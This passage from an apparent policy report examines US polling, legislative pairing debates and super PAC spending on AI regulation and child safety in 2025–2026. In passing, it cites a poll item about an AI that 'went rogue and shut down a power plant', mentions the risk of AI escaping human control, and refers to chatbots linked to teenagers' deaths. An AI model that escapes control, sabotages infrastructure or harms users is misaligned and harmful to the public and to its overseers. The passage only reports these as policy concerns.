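| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Should the federal government or the states lead on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% unsure | Federal: Democrats 57%, Republicans 47% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 | Should Congress use a military spending bill to block states from regulating AI? | 57% oppose, 19% support | Oppose: Harris voters 70%, Trump voters 43% |
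| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Almost 6,200 voters | Should Congress make AI companies liable for harms to children? | About 80% support | Strong support in both parties |

Democrats and Republicans differ by 22 points on whether the government has done too little, but by only 9 on whether AI will harm children's safety. The gap is narrower because fewer Democrats express concern about children's safety than about government inaction, not because more Republicans do. The questions measure different things, but the results give little reason to think a children's clause would win over Republican voters who oppose broader rules.

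Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found similar support in October. Two-thirds of Americans, including 61% of Republicans, wanted more AI regulation, and 12% wanted less. But only 21% put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress, compared with 61% for inflation. The share choosing AI had tripled since December 2025. Still, many voters may never learn how their representative voted on an AI bill.

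Two poll findings on preemption seem to contradict each other, but both can be true. Annenberg's respondents preferred federal to state leadership by more than three to one. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stricter rules, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters trust the states over the federal government by about the same margin. Someone may want Congress to lead, trust it less than the states, and object to a law that stops states from acting.

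Public Citizen also cites a poll in which 81% of likely voters agreed that Congress should not ban state laws protecting children's safety and privacy online. That is 24 points more than the share who opposed preemption in the November poll, which did not mention children. The mention of children probably explains some of the difference, and the question's format may explain some too, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

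The most lopsided result comes from a September 2025 poll in which voters, by nine to one, wanted Congress to prioritize safer chatbots for children over measures to help the AI industry, such as preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) gives the sample size as 2,000. Respondents had to choose between the two priorities, so the poll doesn't show how they would judge a bill containing both, which is what the White House later offered. Inside Telecom's *Americans Overwhelmingly Demand AI Safeguards, Survey Shows* describes the nine-to-one result differently, as support for stopping chatbots from engaging sexually with minors, a much narrower proposal.

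### What experiments have tested

A pollster could measure how mentioning children affects support for an AI bill by describing the same bill to two randomly chosen groups and mentioning children to only one. No published study appears to have done this. Each group would need nearly 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70%, so even a large national poll could miss a useful effect.

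In a related experiment, Toscano and Stone randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for data-centre power. Respondents then said whether the position made them more or less likely to support the candidate.

Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best, both groups were less likely to favour Republicans who supported preemption, but supporting it did not hurt Republican candidates elsewhere. The text gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and Toscano and Stone advise taking people's reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt". No candidate held two of the positions at once, so the experiment cannot show whether support for protecting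 children would make up for supporting preemption.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented policies whose features vary at random. On average, respondents in seven countries preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. The study seems to have tested general features of regulation, not the effect of presenting a rule as a child safety measure.

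For frontier rules, the most useful evidence comes from ordinary survey questions in which Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy per cent chose fines if an AI system convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Voters seem willing to punish catastrophes even when the question doesn't mention children. But these questions describe damage already done, and safety plans meant to prevent such damage could be less popular.

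### The case for pairing

Supporters of pairing can point to harm that has already happened. An opinion article in the Deseret News backing Utah's HB 286 discussed the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, alongside the danger of AI escaping human control. It conceded that the danger of losing control "might seem too hypothetical for some". A sponsor can explain the two deaths to a colleague in a minute, and neither needs a technical background.

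But a death linked to a chatbot is mainly an argument for changing chatbots. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Character.AI, after several lawsuits, announced it would bar under-18s from live conversations with its chatbots from 25 November 2025. Such a rule does nothing about weapons or cyberattacks. A legislator moved by Setzer's death could vote for a similar one and see no reason to add safety plans for frontier models.

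Bereaved parents are also persuasive witnesses, because they can describe what a product did to their own child and legislators find it hard to dismiss them as lobbyists. Some have supported whole bundles, as nine did in their letter on HB 286, but their credibility can also hurt a bundle. In March 2026 the National Parents Union's *Parents Demand Real AI Guardrails* (2026) urged Congress to reject the House's KIDS Act. The group's president, Keri Rodrigues, said the bill would let technology companies write their own rules, remove states' power over them "and call it child safety".

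The strongest political argument for pairing is that children's safety has support in both parties. KOSA received 91 Senate votes in 2024. However, the parties agree more about the problem than about the remedy. On the same day in August 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA without dissent but split along party lines over age checks for pornography sites. A sponsor who adds a children's section to an AI bill must choose specific remedies, and some of them will bring new opponents.

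*If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (Thayer, 2026) defends pairing as a fair exchange. Thayer, who heads the Digital Progress Institute, argues that the more state law Congress displaces, the more protection it must provide. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, would require the least. Conflict preemption, which displaces only state laws that interfere with federal law, could be paired with KOSA and age checks in app stores. Field preemption, which largely closes a subject to the states, would also require age checks on pornography sites and a right to sue chatbot companies.

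This scale works well for state laws about children but less well for AI laws in general, because every protection Thayer lists is a children's measure. A worker who lost a state rule on biased hiring software would get nothing in return.

### Objections to pairing

Civil-liberties groups object that protecting children can mean checking everyone's age and limiting what adults can say or read. TechRadar's *I took the UK's online safety survey* reports that more than 400 scientists have called for a moratorium on mandatory age verification because of its risks. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) complains that the federal app store bill would make adults prove their age even to download a weather app.

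Polls on age checks are easy to misread. Comms Room's *UNSW survey reveals public demand for action on child safety* reports that 88% of Australians supported identity checks for all users to protect minors from online predators, a purpose few people would want to oppose. In *Survey on Canadians' Preference for Social Media Age Verification Policies*, Chan, Wood-MacLean and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of Canadians thought a social media ban would make children safer, but opinion on how to verify ages was scattered, and one in five people was unsure.

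Legislators can reduce the problem by letting companies protect everyone by default, as California's Design Code does. A new industry standard called AgeKey is meant to verify age without storing sensitive data for long, although Lau and colleagues note that it might not satisfy the GUARD Act. Such designs would help a stand-alone children's bill just as much. Pairing adds another difficulty, because a legislator who rejects the age checks must also vote against the wider AI rules.

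Opponents of regulation suspect that a children's clause disguises a general AI bill. Utah's House speaker made a similar complaint about HB 286. Justin Haskins of the free-market Heartland Institute shares some of this suspicion, writing in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that "safety" often becomes a pretext for policing speech in Democratic states. But he defends HB 286 because it created no new regulator and gave private citizens no right to sue.

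That defence shows that the bill's requirements were light, but it doesn't show that the bill was mainly about children. A better answer to the charge of disguise is that the bill set out its frontier rules openly, in their own section. The charge fits better when a children's bill defines its terms so broadly that it covers other products, as trade groups said of California's AB 1064.

Child-safety advocates have a different complaint, which several of them made about the June 2026 deal. They say politicians treat their cause as a bargaining chip. Even Loesel, who wanted the White House to abandon that deal, called it "a rare opening" for children's bills stuck in the Senate. Advocates with no prospect of a separate vote may reasonably accept a trade, but the risk depends on what their measure is paired with. If it is paired with preemption, children could lose state protections they already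 have. Pairing it with frontier safety rules takes nothing from children if the joint bill passes, but those rules could cause the whole bill to fail, including the children's measure.

People who work on catastrophic AI risk have reason to worry that pairing will shift attention, and eventually the legal text, towards chatbots. No prominent group in the field seems to have argued this publicly at any length, but some evidence supports it. Utah's House passed a chatbot bill but not HB 286, and in 2026 states enacted many more chatbot laws than frontier safety laws.

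The frontier bills might have failed anyway, so those results do not show that one kind of law crowded out the other. The public is still interested in the larger dangers. In Navigator Research's October poll, 44% of Americans put safety and security among their top two concerns about AI, more than chose any other category. That category was broad, combining threats to humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons.

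### Money and organisation

Two networks led the AI industry's spending on the 2026 midterms. Both work through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited sums and campaign independently of candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. It runs one super PAC aimed at Democrats and another at Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced $125 million of Leading the Future's funding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

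Its main rival, Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards. The group says it had raised $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Koltai counts $40 million from Anthropic, which barred the use of its money for elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and it funds three super PACs. Leading the Future has a similar offshoot, Build American AI, which pays for advertising on issues instead of candidates.

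Meta also set up two committees to support candidates friendly to AI. On the other side, the super PAC Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026) reported that Public First Action also began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards.

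The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

### How the campaigns used child safety

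Public First Action's first advertisement featured children. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the advertisement, which ran in Tennessee in February, supported Marsha Blackburn's KOSA together with her Trump America AI Act. A group concerned with AI safety in general thus promoted the pairing a month before Blackburn published her draft.

The industry side invoked children in its attacks on Bores. According to News Times' *AI giants are funding ad wars in races across the country* (2026), one advertisement noted that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, had once supported Bores, followed by the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Bores had already accused the industry of wanting "unbridled AI at the expense of our kids' brains". Both sides were arguing about the RAISE Act, a frontier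 safety law.

Build American AI took a softer approach by paying social media influencers. A WIRED article reprinted by Tech Oversight (2026) describes one influencer, who covers family life and children's sports, posting about how AI helped her stay organised.

Some opponents of Leading the Future exaggerated. QuitGPT's campaign website, *Bleeding the Future*, says Leading the Future's donors tried to ban all state AI laws, including those that protect children from sexual abuse. But the House's 2025 moratorium exempted criminal laws, though not all civil ones.

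Child safety was probably not the main theme of either network's advertising. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video campaigns, found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The election results are weak evidence of whether the messages about children worked. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats won both chambers that year. Leading the Future had put most of its general election money into safe seats, where advertisements were unlikely to change the result.
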